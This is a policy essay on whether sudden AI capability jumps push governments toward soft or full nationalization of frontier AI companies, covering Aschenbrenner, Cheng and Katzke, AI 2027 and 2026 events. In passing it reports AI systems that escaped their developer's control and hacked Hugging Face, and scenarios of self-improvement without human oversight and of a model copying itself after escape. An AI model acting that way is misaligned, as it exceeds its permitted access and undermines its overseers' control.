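# Whether visible jumps in AI capability lead governments to intervene in or nationalize AI companies

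## What counts as a visible capability jump and as nationalization

Frontier AI companies are the firms that develop the most capable AI models of their time. In 2026 the American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and none is owned by the government. Some writers on AI policy doubt that this can last. They expect a sudden, public advance in what the models can do to push a government into regulating, directing or seizing the companies. Their claim has three parts: people outside the company see the jump, the state responds, and the response changes who holds power over the technology.

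Any step between an AI advance and government control of the companies can fail on its own. A company can keep an advance to itself, or the advance can come in steps too small for anyone to react to. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, even the point at which models start to improve themselves will not be a single event like the first atomic test in New Mexico. Officials can also see an advance and leave the companies alone because they dislike regulation or fear losing ground to China. And a government can act without shifting much power, since a fine or a reporting rule leaves the same executives in charge.

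A government could also take over AI companies for financial reasons, without a jump in capability. Schneier, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposes turning the two companies into national labs under democratic control if they fail in the financial markets.

### When a jump is visible

A visible capability jump is a large, sudden advance in what AI systems can do that officials or the public see. Steady improvement does not count, even if it adds up to a large advance over several years, because there is no particular moment to react to. A breakthrough inside a laboratory counts only once officials or the public learn of it.

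Officials and the public may learn of the same advance at different times. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The public heard through a government announcement on December 2, followed by what *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes as a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. The companies are not publishing their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries, so outsiders have little means of judging how big the advance was.

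### Four things that can alarm a government

A higher benchmark score, a demonstrated dangerous ability, a harmful incident and a developer's warning can each alarm officials. They are evidence of different things, and a government may react to one and ignore another.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare models with one another and sometimes with people. Anthropic's 2026 claim that its model Mythos does better than humans on some cybersecurity tasks is roughly this kind of result. Scores change often, and officials need experts to explain what a given rise means. Some scores will never reach the public. The executive order that President Trump issued on June 2 set up a voluntary process for classified benchmarking of models before release, so a jump could be visible only to the company and a few officials.

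A demonstrated dangerous ability is something a model has done that would cause serious harm in the wrong hands. Unlike a score, it shows what the harm would be. The cryptography findings are the clearest case of 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House maintained they "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The government still called for a faster move to encryption without the same weaknesses.

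A badly set up test can cause an incident even if the AI model is no better than last year's. The 2026 example is the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after OpenAI lost control of some of its AI systems. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and antitrust regulator, is investigating OpenAI over the incident. Incidents can draw a response without any new policy, perhaps because they give an agency a victim and a case under laws it already enforces.

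Companies also warn about their own models. In early June 2026, Anthropic cautioned that its systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight, and it joined OpenAI in asking Congress for more safeguards (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Developers know their models better than officials do, but they also gain commercially from seeming powerful, so officials have to decide how far to believe them. A warning can hurt the company whether or not officials believe it. According to The Cairo Review, a lab that declares a model too dangerous for general release has "already conceded the central premise behind state control".

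The most forceful American intervention of 2026 does not fit any of these neatly. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person without a license, and Anthropic concluded that it had to shut them down for everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) traces the order to Amazon security researchers who had reportedly found a way around the models' guardrails. On this account, the alarm was about a flaw in the safeguards, but capability still played an indirect role, because such a flaw matters only if the model is capable enough to be dangerous. Rasser also acknowledges that some would call the order retaliation, because the Pentagon and Anthropic had been quarrelling for months. Testing the three-link claim therefore requires asking what triggered each government response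 and whether it would have happened anyway.

### A ladder of state involvement

Strictly, full nationalization means that the state takes ownership of a company or its assets and runs it. Most government interventions in companies stop well short of that. The table sets out eight levels of intervention according to who decides what.

| Rung | Who decides what |
|---|---|
| Information sharing | The company decides what to build and sell. Officials learn about test results, incidents and computing capacity. |
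| Pre-release review | Officials test a model before the public can use it. Under a voluntary scheme the company still decides whether to release it. |
| Release restrictions | Officials decide who may use a finished model. The company decides the rest. |
| Procurement pressure | Officials decide whether the state and its contractors buy from the company. The company decides whether to change its terms to keep them. |
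| Equity stake or golden share | Managers run the company. The state votes its shares, or vetoes certain decisions through a golden share, whatever that share's size. |
| Compelled production | Officials decide what the company must supply and on what terms. The owners keep the company. |
| Centralized project | A single state-directed program decides which frontier models to build, and absorbs or replaces the competing companies. |
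| Full nationalization | The state owns the company and makes the decisions. |

Soft nationalization covers the middle of the table, where the state gains control over what a company builds, releases or sells but ownership stays private. The line between ordinary regulation and soft nationalization is partly a matter of judgment. A power to stop a release counts as soft nationalization, but a duty to report probably does not by itself, because the company still makes its own decisions.

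Even information sharing comes in weaker and stronger forms. It is weaker when officials have only a company's self-reports, because the company then in effect chooses what they know. Six companies that signed a White House accord agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, wants more than the companies' own assurances, and in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* he discusses ways for officials to verify safety claims independently.

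Pre-release review was voluntary in 2026. The June 2 order asked companies to submit advanced models for 30 days before release, and the administration finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but did not make it public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The June 12 letter restricted release outright. The government had already applied procurement pressure in March, when the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models. Before that, the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to force changes to Anthropic's terms of service. It is unclear how the act could have applied, according to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. In June, Trump said the government might take direct equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

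The top two rungs remain scenarios and proposals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a centralized "US National Project", in which the US government races to develop advanced AI and establish unilateral control over its development worldwide.

Governments need not move through these levels of intervention in order. The United States restricted the release of two models ten days after it had set up a voluntary review scheme. Rasser complains that officials had no proportionate option between leaving a company alone and shutting its models down. A higher level of intervention also doesn't always constrain a company more. A small government stake without votes would barely affect what a company releases, whereas the June letter, which transferred no shares, took two models off the market worldwide for 18 days.

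### Ownership and control

Ownership is a claim on a company's profits and assets, usually with voting rights. Control is the power to decide what the company builds, releases and sells. A state can have one with very little of the other. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions two proposals that would do this. One would distribute AI profits to citizens through publicly held nonvoting shares, which provide income but no control. The other would give governments golden shares, which provide hardly any income but carry a veto when public safety is at risk. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 aims for both ownership and control through a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI firms, payable in stock that would come with voting rights and board seats.

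A government can control a company it does not own by threatening it. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael, a senior defense official and member of the task force, vowed in an interview to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government. The Cato Institute suspects that agreements reached under such a threat are voluntary in name only. If that is right, a list of formal orders will understate how much control the government has.

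China is the more developed case. The Cairo Review's preferred term for it is "state steering." Beijing can shape what its private AI companies do through data rules, model registration, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power, so it has less need to seize them. Taking ownership could even backfire, because it would not stop researchers from leaving, and a nationalized lab that lost its best ones might fall behind despite privileged access to state computing.

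### Private, state and mixed concentration of power

Private concentration of power means that a few companies or their leaders gain power that elections, courts and competitors can no longer check. Ackerman (2026) raises this concern in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, where he compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that nobody should leave to oligarchs.

State concentration of power means that a government, or a faction within it, gains the same kind of unchecked power. In the Cato Institute's example, the executive can declare a model unfit for release without publishing its reasons, which leaves the company with nothing to contest in court, and a president could use that power to punish a company whose model he considers "too woke". Barnett and Scher also list authoritarian power grabs among the ways a national project could go wrong.

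In the mixed case, officials and company leaders hold power together and help each other escape the usual checks. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, warned in June that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. A government that owns part of a company has a reason to protect that company's profits, and a company that depends on official licenses and contracts has a reason to do what officials want. Companies may even seek this arrangement. Lichtenberg reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, privately pitched a government stake to administration officials well before Sanders announced his bill.

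In these definitions, the absence of checks matters more than the size of the company or agency. A nationalized lab that answers to Congress and the courts could concentrate power less than a private lab that answers only to its founder, but it would concentrate power more if Congress and the courts did not restrain the president.

### The actors, and two separate questions

"The government" is several bodies with different interests. In the White House, the Super Intelligence Force coordinates AI policy. Trump announced it on October 4, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its leader. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Security agencies such as the Pentagon and the National Security Agency buy AI models as well as oversee them,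 so they have their own reasons to want assured access to the models they rely on. According to reports in June, the NSA was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks.

Congress can write binding rules, but a bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and 67 in the Senate plus 290 in the House to override a presidential veto, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. The White House is wary of Congress legislating. According to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, Michael warned in November that without a clear federal framework "535 legislators" might write a law that kills the industry.

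The companies lobby all of these bodies, sometimes for opposing positions. Amazon's part in the June order shows that cloud providers that host the models can matter as much as the developers. China is relevant both as the rival whose progress American officials cite and as a state with its own frontier companies to manage.

What governments will do and what they should do are separate questions, and people who agree on one often disagree on the other. Alex Karp, the head of the defense software company Palantir, says he has been warning other technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". Ackerman wants nationalization. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes it and describes calls for central control as something every major technological revolution eventually produces. Barnett and Scher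 consider a US national project one of the more likely scenarios, but they think it would carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe and would prefer an internationally coordinated halt.

Evidence about what governments will do seldom settles what they should do, or vice versa. The June order is evidence of what an American administration will do under pressure, but it leaves open whether the order was wise. Public opinion links the two questions, because what voters think a government should do affects what it will do. According to Wiblin, four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, yet Trump still opposes binding regulation.

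## The view that governments will take over frontier AI

The best-known prediction of a takeover is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI) alongside the essays, so he stood to profit if investors came to agree with him. AGI here means AI that can do knowledge work at least as well as people.

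In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He also argues that the project is the only sane option. He commits more firmly to the timing than to the form. Literal nationalization might happen, he writes, but he expects "a more suave orchestration", in which the Pentagon deals with AI companies much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The project would be centralized but might have private owners.

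Some of the events he expected to come first have happened. He predicted frightening demonstrations, such as AI systems that hack on their own, and a somber mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027. In 2026 OpenAI's systems hacked Hugging Face, and Trump set up a task force under his intelligence chief. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts.

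The project Aschenbrenner forecast has not happened. The companies have not merged, and Congress has not appropriated the trillions. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, reported in early December that Washington had passed no new laws and done no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for oversight. Aschenbrenner's window runs to the end of 2028, so his forecast has not failed, but none of its largest steps has happened yet.

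### The argument, premise by premise

The case for expecting a takeover rests on five claims: officials will notice the advance in AI, they will judge the technology militarily decisive, private companies cannot protect it from foreign theft, no state leaves such a weapon in private hands, and the state has the means to take it. A takeover requires most of these to be true at about the same time.

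Aschenbrenner expects officials to wake up to AI much as they did to the pandemic in 2020. Few officials took the pandemic seriously in late February, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He expects each year's leap in AI to convince more scientists, executives and officials until they agree that AGI is close.

But an AI system that speeds up AI research inside a company may be harder to notice than a pandemic, which fills hospitals. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a forecasting workshop whose participants thought that such a system might lack attention-grabbing features and that the government might therefore move too late. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questions the assumption that AGI is imminent at all. If it is not, officials will have no shock to notice by 2028.

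The reply to the workshop's worry is that companies now tell officials what they find, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the cryptography findings. Aschenbrenner also concedes that Washington will act late, as it did with the atomic bomb, when more than two years passed between Einstein's letter to the president and a full-scale effort. The events of 2026 support the claim that officials will notice, but it is much less certain that they will notice in time to run a project.

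**Officials will judge the technology decisive.** Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. The strongest objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, points out that his processors are used in video games, logistics and medical imaging, and The Cairo Review reports his remark that he "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". Huang has a commercial interest in opposing a weapons-style regime, which would restrict the chips he sells, but that doesn't make his point wrong.

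Aschenbrenner answers that nuclear technology also had civilian uses, yet the government kept the weapons for itself. He expects private companies to sell civilian applications of superintelligence once the initial danger has passed. This comparison shows how officials could act on such a judgment, but not that they will reach it. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos against Chinese networks is evidence that officials find these models useful in cyber operations, which is far short of finding them decisive. In December the White House played down the cryptography findings. Of the five claims, this one has the least support from the events of 2026.

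**Companies cannot protect model weights.** A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Aschenbrenner expects Chinese intelligence to make stealing the weights its top priority, and he doubts that any private company could prevent the theft. Adequate security would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in secure facilities and physical protection of data centers. He thinks the need for this security is enough on its own to require a government project, and that proof of Chinese infiltration could well trigger one.

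The threat of theft is a strong argument for closer state supervision but a weak one for state ownership, because the state could provide much of the needed protection without taking over the companies. In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI says the government has classified intelligence, security expertise and secure computing that no company can replicate, and proposes building on existing voluntary commitments and testing partnerships. OpenAI would obviously prefer partnership to seizure. Still, a company whose staff need government vetting and have less freedom to leave has given up a good deal of control, even if the arrangement is called a partnership.

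Aschenbrenner argues that no state would leave a weapon like superintelligence in private hands. He compares a startup that develops it to Uber improvising the atomic bomb, and notes that private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but the government never lets them hold a complete one. In his view, chief executives should not command superintelligence, just as they should not command nuclear weapons. He argues that courts, constitutions and military norms have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, quoted in the Cairo Review, mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence.

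Aschenbrenner himself mentions a counterexample, Boeing, which built bombers for the US military and remained a private company. Supporters of this view can reply that Boeing hands over the finished aircraft, while an AI company usually keeps its model on servers that it controls or rents and can change the terms of use. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about this kind of control.

Many politicians also dislike state ownership. In Semafor's *Debatable*, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, worries that the government would be tied to one company when a better one came along, and his colleague Josh Hawley says he does not want "big government owning Big Tech". But they are objecting to equity stakes, and Aschenbrenner's project could go ahead without any. Dislike of state ownership is therefore more likely to change the form of a takeover than to prevent one.

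**The state has the means.** Congress showed in 2020 that it could find trillions of dollars in weeks, and the Defense Production Act gives the president some power to compel private companies. But the workshop's participants cited tight budgets, a lack of expertise inside the government and a preference for private enterprise. The pandemic spending is also poor evidence that the government could run a research program, which is much harder than sending money to households and firms. Aschenbrenner says he is not confident that a government project would handle the dangers well, but he thinks the alternative is worse. He expects the companies to do the work under government direction. That makes the claim that the state has the means more believable, but it also makes the government dependent on the companies it is supposed to be taking over.

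The workshop put numbers on the overall question. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone in the United States builds one by 2035. To count, the government had to decide when training starts and stops, and also acquire the finished model. The average estimate was 34%. The participants split it by form:

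| Form of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalization of a company midway through the work | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of a company | 3% |

These are guesses by eleven people in a three-hour session. Their average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%, and discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. The historical data that the organizers supplied did not settle the matter either, since the US government had led 78% of the past megaprojects in it but only 23% of the past AI developments. The guesses still show that the participants thought a government project quite possible, and seizing a company one of the least likely ways to get one.

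### When a crash program makes sense

Aschenbrenner assumes that the government will launch a project once it sees what is coming. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) ask when a state would have good reason to launch one. Their answer depends on a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily a state can put many people and a lot of money to work on it at once. A problem with a small surface area needs theoretical breakthroughs that have to come in sequence, and extra money hardly speeds them up. They write that the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew which sub-problems to solve.

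Once a field has a list of well-defined sub-problems, more money speeds up progress. Levin and Maas call this stage the "runway", and they call a massively funded effort to reach the goal within a few years a "sprint". They compare sprints to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, each of which took about 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year when they wrote. The Large Hadron Collider, by contrast, cost about $475 million a year to build. They expected a sprint toward AGI to be too expensive for the private sector.

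Levin and Maas argue that officials' incentives change suddenly if they come to believe that the field has reached the runway. A government that thinks it can sprint will assume that its rival can too, and may start first even if it is unsure. States can also misjudge whether the field is ready. Between 1983 and 1993 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on such a sprint when the science was far too immature.

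Levin and Maas propose six signals that the runway is near:

- researchers have a clear set of sub-problems that would add up to AGI;
- they can estimate how much progress a given amount of data and computing power buys;
- progress depends more on capital than on rare talent;
- several approaches can proceed in parallel;
- experiments give quick results;
- companies and governments behave as if the goal were within reach.

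In 2020 they relied mainly on the last of these. No lab had annual funding even in the billions of dollars, almost none of the top labs claimed to have a complete roadmap, and there were no credible rumors of a secret state program. They concluded that the field had probably not reached the runway.

In 2026 the same signal suggests something different. On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed humans, and Amodei proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. People who believed that basic theory was still missing would have little reason to propose either. Amodei's proposal is also evidence about the speed of experiments, since it makes sense only if models already help build their successors. Capital matters more too. Aschenbrenner expected companies to be training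 models on clusters costing more than $100 billion by 2027 or 2028, which is about the amount that Levin and Maas thought only rich states could afford.

A clear set of sub-problems is harder to find. AGI has no test as definite as a nuclear detonation, and the companies themselves doubt that they can control what they are building. Altman and Brockman warn that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence, one that shares human goals, might be beyond human control. Amodei says Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Lack of money did not cause that delay. The field looks nearly ready on capability, but safety may still require a breakthrough that more money would not speed up.

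The government's conduct is also ambiguous. Levin and Maas would count an abrupt nationalist turn in AI policy as a hint that officials think the runway has arrived, and the June order barring foreign access to two Anthropic models fits that description. But the order restricted a company rather than speeding up its work, as a sprint would. If private companies are already sprinting, a state would gain little by adding funds and would instead step in to prevent theft, misuse or loss of control. These risks could justify a takeover, but they could also justify slowing the work down, which Levin and Maas did not have in mind.

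### The state's role in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) turns the general forecast into a dated story about OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the field. The story draws on trend extrapolation and about 25 tabletop exercises. Early on, when OpenBrain trains a model that could help terrorists design bioweapons, the government relies on the company's assurance that the model will refuse malicious requests.

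Security concerns then bring the government and OpenBrain closer. In early 2026 OpenBrain can stop only low-priority attacks from capable hacking groups, and it is far from being able to defend against other countries' intelligence services. In mid-2026 China begins to nationalize its AI research and plans to steal OpenBrain's model weights. Late that year the Pentagon quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, though its own bureaucracy slows the work. In January 2027 the company's safety team finds that a new model could survive and copy itself if it escaped. By some point in 2027, according to the forecasting workshop's summary of the plot, the government has a close partnership with OpenBrain and controls key decisions on training and deployment.

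AI 2027 has two endings. In the more hopeful one, called the slowdown ending, the United States centralizes computing power, combines its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers. The merger gives OpenBrain more resources, so the intervention strengthens the leading company as well as constraining it. Senior OpenBrain and government officials control the resulting superintelligence and together gain power over everyone else's future.

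Government contracts and restrictions have come earlier than in the scenario. OpenAI had already signed its Pentagon deal by early March 2026, and the June order restricted a release about a year before the government starts making such decisions in the scenario. The government stepped in because of a dispute over terms of use and a flaw in a model's guardrails, whereas in the scenario it does so because of growing military interest and fear of Chinese theft. *AI 2027* is also not independent confirmation of Aschenbrenner's forecast, because its best-known author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is another former OpenAI researcher and both forecasts depend on very rapid progress. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since added that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

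### Whether the companies are inviting it

When AI companies say that their products will transform war and work, they are also making a case for state control. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026), published in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, argues that if executives are right about the damage to people's livelihoods, they can hardly call partial nationalization unfair.

In March, at a Washington summit organized by the investment firm a16z, Alex Karp of Palantir warned that if Silicon Valley believed it would take away everyone's white-collar job and also refused to help the military, it should expect "nationalization of our technology". Fortune (2026) reported that he used a slur for anyone who thought otherwise. In June he told CNBC that within two years people would find Senator Sanders's demand for 50% of the companies too modest. The Next Web's *Palantir's Karp says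 Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* points out that he did not address what nationalization would mean for Palantir, which sells AI to governments and militaries. Karp's warning also promotes Palantir's business, which benefits when technology companies feel obliged to serve the Pentagon.

In a question session on X, Altman imagined a company telling the government that China was rushing ahead and that Washington was "very behind", and then refusing to help. He said he would not react well in the officials' place. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* reproduces the exchange, in which he adds that unelected company leaders should not have as much power as an elected government. His remark is more about companies refusing to help than about nationalization. He also had a contract to defend, since OpenAI had signed with the Pentagon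 hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*. However, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), Altman also called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent".

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blames politicians as well as companies. In June he opposed the Sanders bill (Ma, 2026) and warned conservatives that a future Democratic administration would use the AI regulations they were considering against them. By December he was co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, and he dismissed Amodei's proposals as "regulatory capture" because large labs could absorb the fixed costs and makers of small custom models could not. On this view, the companies' warnings invite state control because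 the largest companies expect to benefit from it. Sacks has interests of his own. He helped shape the light-touch policy he is defending, and he works in venture capital, which does well when startups face few rules.

The Cairo Review makes the most careful version of the argument. It says that the more AI company heads describe their work as comparable to weapons or decisive for civilization, the stronger the case becomes for exceptional state authority over releases, computing power and eventually the companies themselves. It singles out Amodei for combining warnings of catastrophe with the claim that democracies must stay ahead of China. In November, Amodei himself suggested that the government should have the power to block training runs and releases.

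Whether officials act on these speakers' claims matters more than why the speakers make them. So far the companies' warnings have led to voluntary agreements, and something else prompted the June order. A government that already wanted a takeover could use the companies' claims to justify it, but nothing in 2026 suggests that the claims alone would make a government want one.

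## The view that governments will control AI companies without owning them

Aschenbrenner expects Washington to merge the leading AI companies into one project. A rival forecast is that the companies will stay separate and private, and the government will control them through licenses, contracts and security rules. Cheng and Katzke (2024) named this forecast in *Soft Nationalization*, two months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared.

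Cheng and Katzke use "soft nationalization" to mean a gradual process in which the government adds instruments of control as its worries about national security grow, and takes full ownership only as a last resort. They start from the fact that private American companies lead the field. They argue that officials will want control because advanced AI will affect military power, for example through autonomous weapons and cyberattacks, and American governments have long treated military and technological superiority as a top priority. Officials will also want the companies to keep moving, and Cheng and Katzke doubt that Washington would slow the work unless China agreed to do the same. A government that wants both control and speed has a good reason to leave the companies in private hands.

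### The case against a single project

The first obstacle to government ownership is money, because a government that took over would have to pay the owners and then fund the companies' spending. Cheng and Katzke put private funding for frontier AI at more than $1 trillion in 2024, when Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than that. Nvidia, which they credited with 80% of the AI chip market, was worth $3 trillion. The sums have grown since. Brookings, a Washington think tank, puts the expected capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in 2026 alone at more than $700 billion, much of it for AI infrastructure.

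Cheng and Katzke also contrast the tens of thousands of people in frontier AI with nuclear research. This contrast is weaker than it looks, since the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. The harder problem for nationalization is that AI researchers who dislike working for the government can join a startup or move abroad. Wartime physicists probably had much less choice.

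Civilian use is a more serious obstacle. The big technology companies build their frontier models into the rest of their business, so a state that seized only the AI lab would also seize a component of products that millions of people use. A merger would also remove competition and the variety of approaches that many officials credit for the American lead.

These arguments are stronger against state ownership than against what Aschenbrenner predicted. Cheng and Katzke read him as forecasting the nationalization of all frontier research, but the project he describes could leave the companies privately owned, so the government would not have to buy anyone out. The project would still end competition and disrupt civilian products. The real difference between the two forecasts is whether the companies will keep competing with one another.

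Cheng and Katzke's political argument is less convincing now. They wrote that nationalization would take a massive ideological shift, because American policymakers have favored private enterprise since the 1980s. The Trump administration has since converted federal grants into a stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel and obtained a golden share in US Steel, moves that Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) criticizes. According to Fortune (2026), Altman has spoken with Sanders about the overlap between their plans for public stakes in AI. Partial government ownership is evidently possible in American politics, although these deals fall far short of a full takeover.

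### Thirteen sets of instruments

Cheng and Katzke sort the government's options into thirteen sets, most of which range from mild to severe. The table lists a mild and a severe form of each, and what the state would gain.

| Set | Mild form | Severe form | What the state gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Live data on operations and incidents | Permanent officials inside the lab | Early knowledge of what the company has built |
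| Management | Official advisers to the leadership | Official choice of directors and executives | Influence over strategy, then control of it |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merger of lab teams into a federal agency | Models that suit official purposes |
| Limits on development | Reports of large training runs | A ban on training above a threshold | Power over which models exist |
| Limits on customers | Lists of major customers | A state agency as sole distributor | Power over who gets the technology |
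| Limits on use | Reports of misuse | Bans on certain applications | Power over what customers do with it |
| Limits on computing | A register of chips | State ownership of large computing clusters | Power over how fast anyone can advance |
| Staff rules | Security clearances | State employment, at the extreme by conscription | Protection against spies, and a hold on scarce experts |
| Research controls | Classification of some results | State ownership of intellectual property | Secrecy, and the right to use the results |
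| Cybersecurity rules | Incident reports | Audits by federal agencies | Protection against theft |
| Containment rules | Isolated test environments | An official off switch | A way to stop a running system |
| Shareholding | A minority stake | A complete buyout | Votes and a share of the profits |
| Profit and tax rules | Limits on moving profits abroad | A cap on investors' returns | Revenue, but no say over models |

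Oversight alone does not let officials decide what AI companies do, but most of the other instruments depend on it, because officials cannot forbid a training run they don't know about. The Cairo Review therefore puts visibility first in its sequence. Officials then gain a say over risky releases and access to models. Later, the labs take on classified work, and the government directs some of their capacity and controls their access to hardware and power. In this account, outright seizure becomes a serious option only if these arrangements fail or there is a crisis.

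Computing power may be the easiest thing for a state to control. jhallard compares the labs to heavy industry because they control land, buildings, grid capacity, gas turbines and large amounts of computing hardware. Officials can count these assets and withhold permission for them, whereas researchers can take their ideas with them when they leave. A government that supplies computing power can also ask for something in return. According to Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, India subsidizes computing for domestic AI companies, and reports suggest that the state could take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI.

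Kalash argues that nationalization usually begins with subsidies, equity stakes, export controls and dependence on state purchasing, and that by this definition it has already begun. The definition is too broad to be much use, since it would cover the European Union's funding for AI factories, which gives the EU little say over any company's models. Cheng and Katzke's list is also too broad, though less so, because it includes government contracts and incident reports, which are ordinary business between a state and an industry. The forecast is more informative if it covers only severe forms of control, in which officials make decisions that the company used to make.

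Three invented scenarios illustrate how a government might combine the instruments. In the mildest, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of American researchers with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. Washington restricts where top researchers may work and travel, places officials in the labs and pays for joint research. In another, set in 2029, the government receives intelligence that China is developing swarms of autonomous drones. It demands military work from the labs, security clearances for key staff and seats on company boards. In the third, set in 2035, a biotech startup's AI makes it easy to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. The government buys the startup, employs its staff and bans private research of that kind.

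Cheng and Katzke present these scenarios as illustrations and do not claim that any is likely. Still, the state takes over only one company completely, a startup with one dangerous technology. None of the obstacles they describe would apply to it, because it is cheap to buy and the wider economy does not depend on its products. The scenarios are also more orderly than events in 2026, when the June order against Anthropic took two models off the market before officials had placed a liaison in any lab or claimed a board seat. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, argues that the order also damaged the administration's own plan to sell American AI abroad. A government that uses whatever powers are available may end up with more control than it wanted over some decisions and very little over others.

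### Whether fear would remove the obstacles

Critics of the soft nationalization thesis object that it treats AI as a normal technology. Compensation, lawsuits and market disruption deter a government that sees AI as an important industry, but they might not deter one that thinks superintelligence could decide the country's fate. The critics argue that officials who were frightened enough would solve the legal and economic problems, leading to full nationalization or something that looked the same in practice.

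The objection is convincing about the legal and financial obstacles, which Congress can change, but less so about the practical ones. Fear would not make a lab easier to separate from the products that depend on it, and it could make researchers more eager to leave. A frightened government might also be especially reluctant to disrupt a successful company in the middle of a race.

Defenders of the thesis answer that officials can get most of what they want without ownership. A government worried about cyberattacks, weapons and Chinese access can control those uses and leave the commercial business alone. Defenders also expect officials to take perhaps three to five years to become as worried as AI safety researchers are, and to try many of the milder measures in the meantime. Whether anyone then felt a need to go further would depend partly on how well those measures worked.

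But this view depends on slow progress. If AI moved from useful to decisive within months, officials would have little time to try milder measures. The view also assumes that dangerous uses can be separated from the rest, which is doubtful for a general-purpose model, since the same skill can find flaws in a Chinese network or an American bank. The Cairo Review describes indirect control as the more likely outcome, except after a sudden jump in capability.

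### Informal power over company leaders

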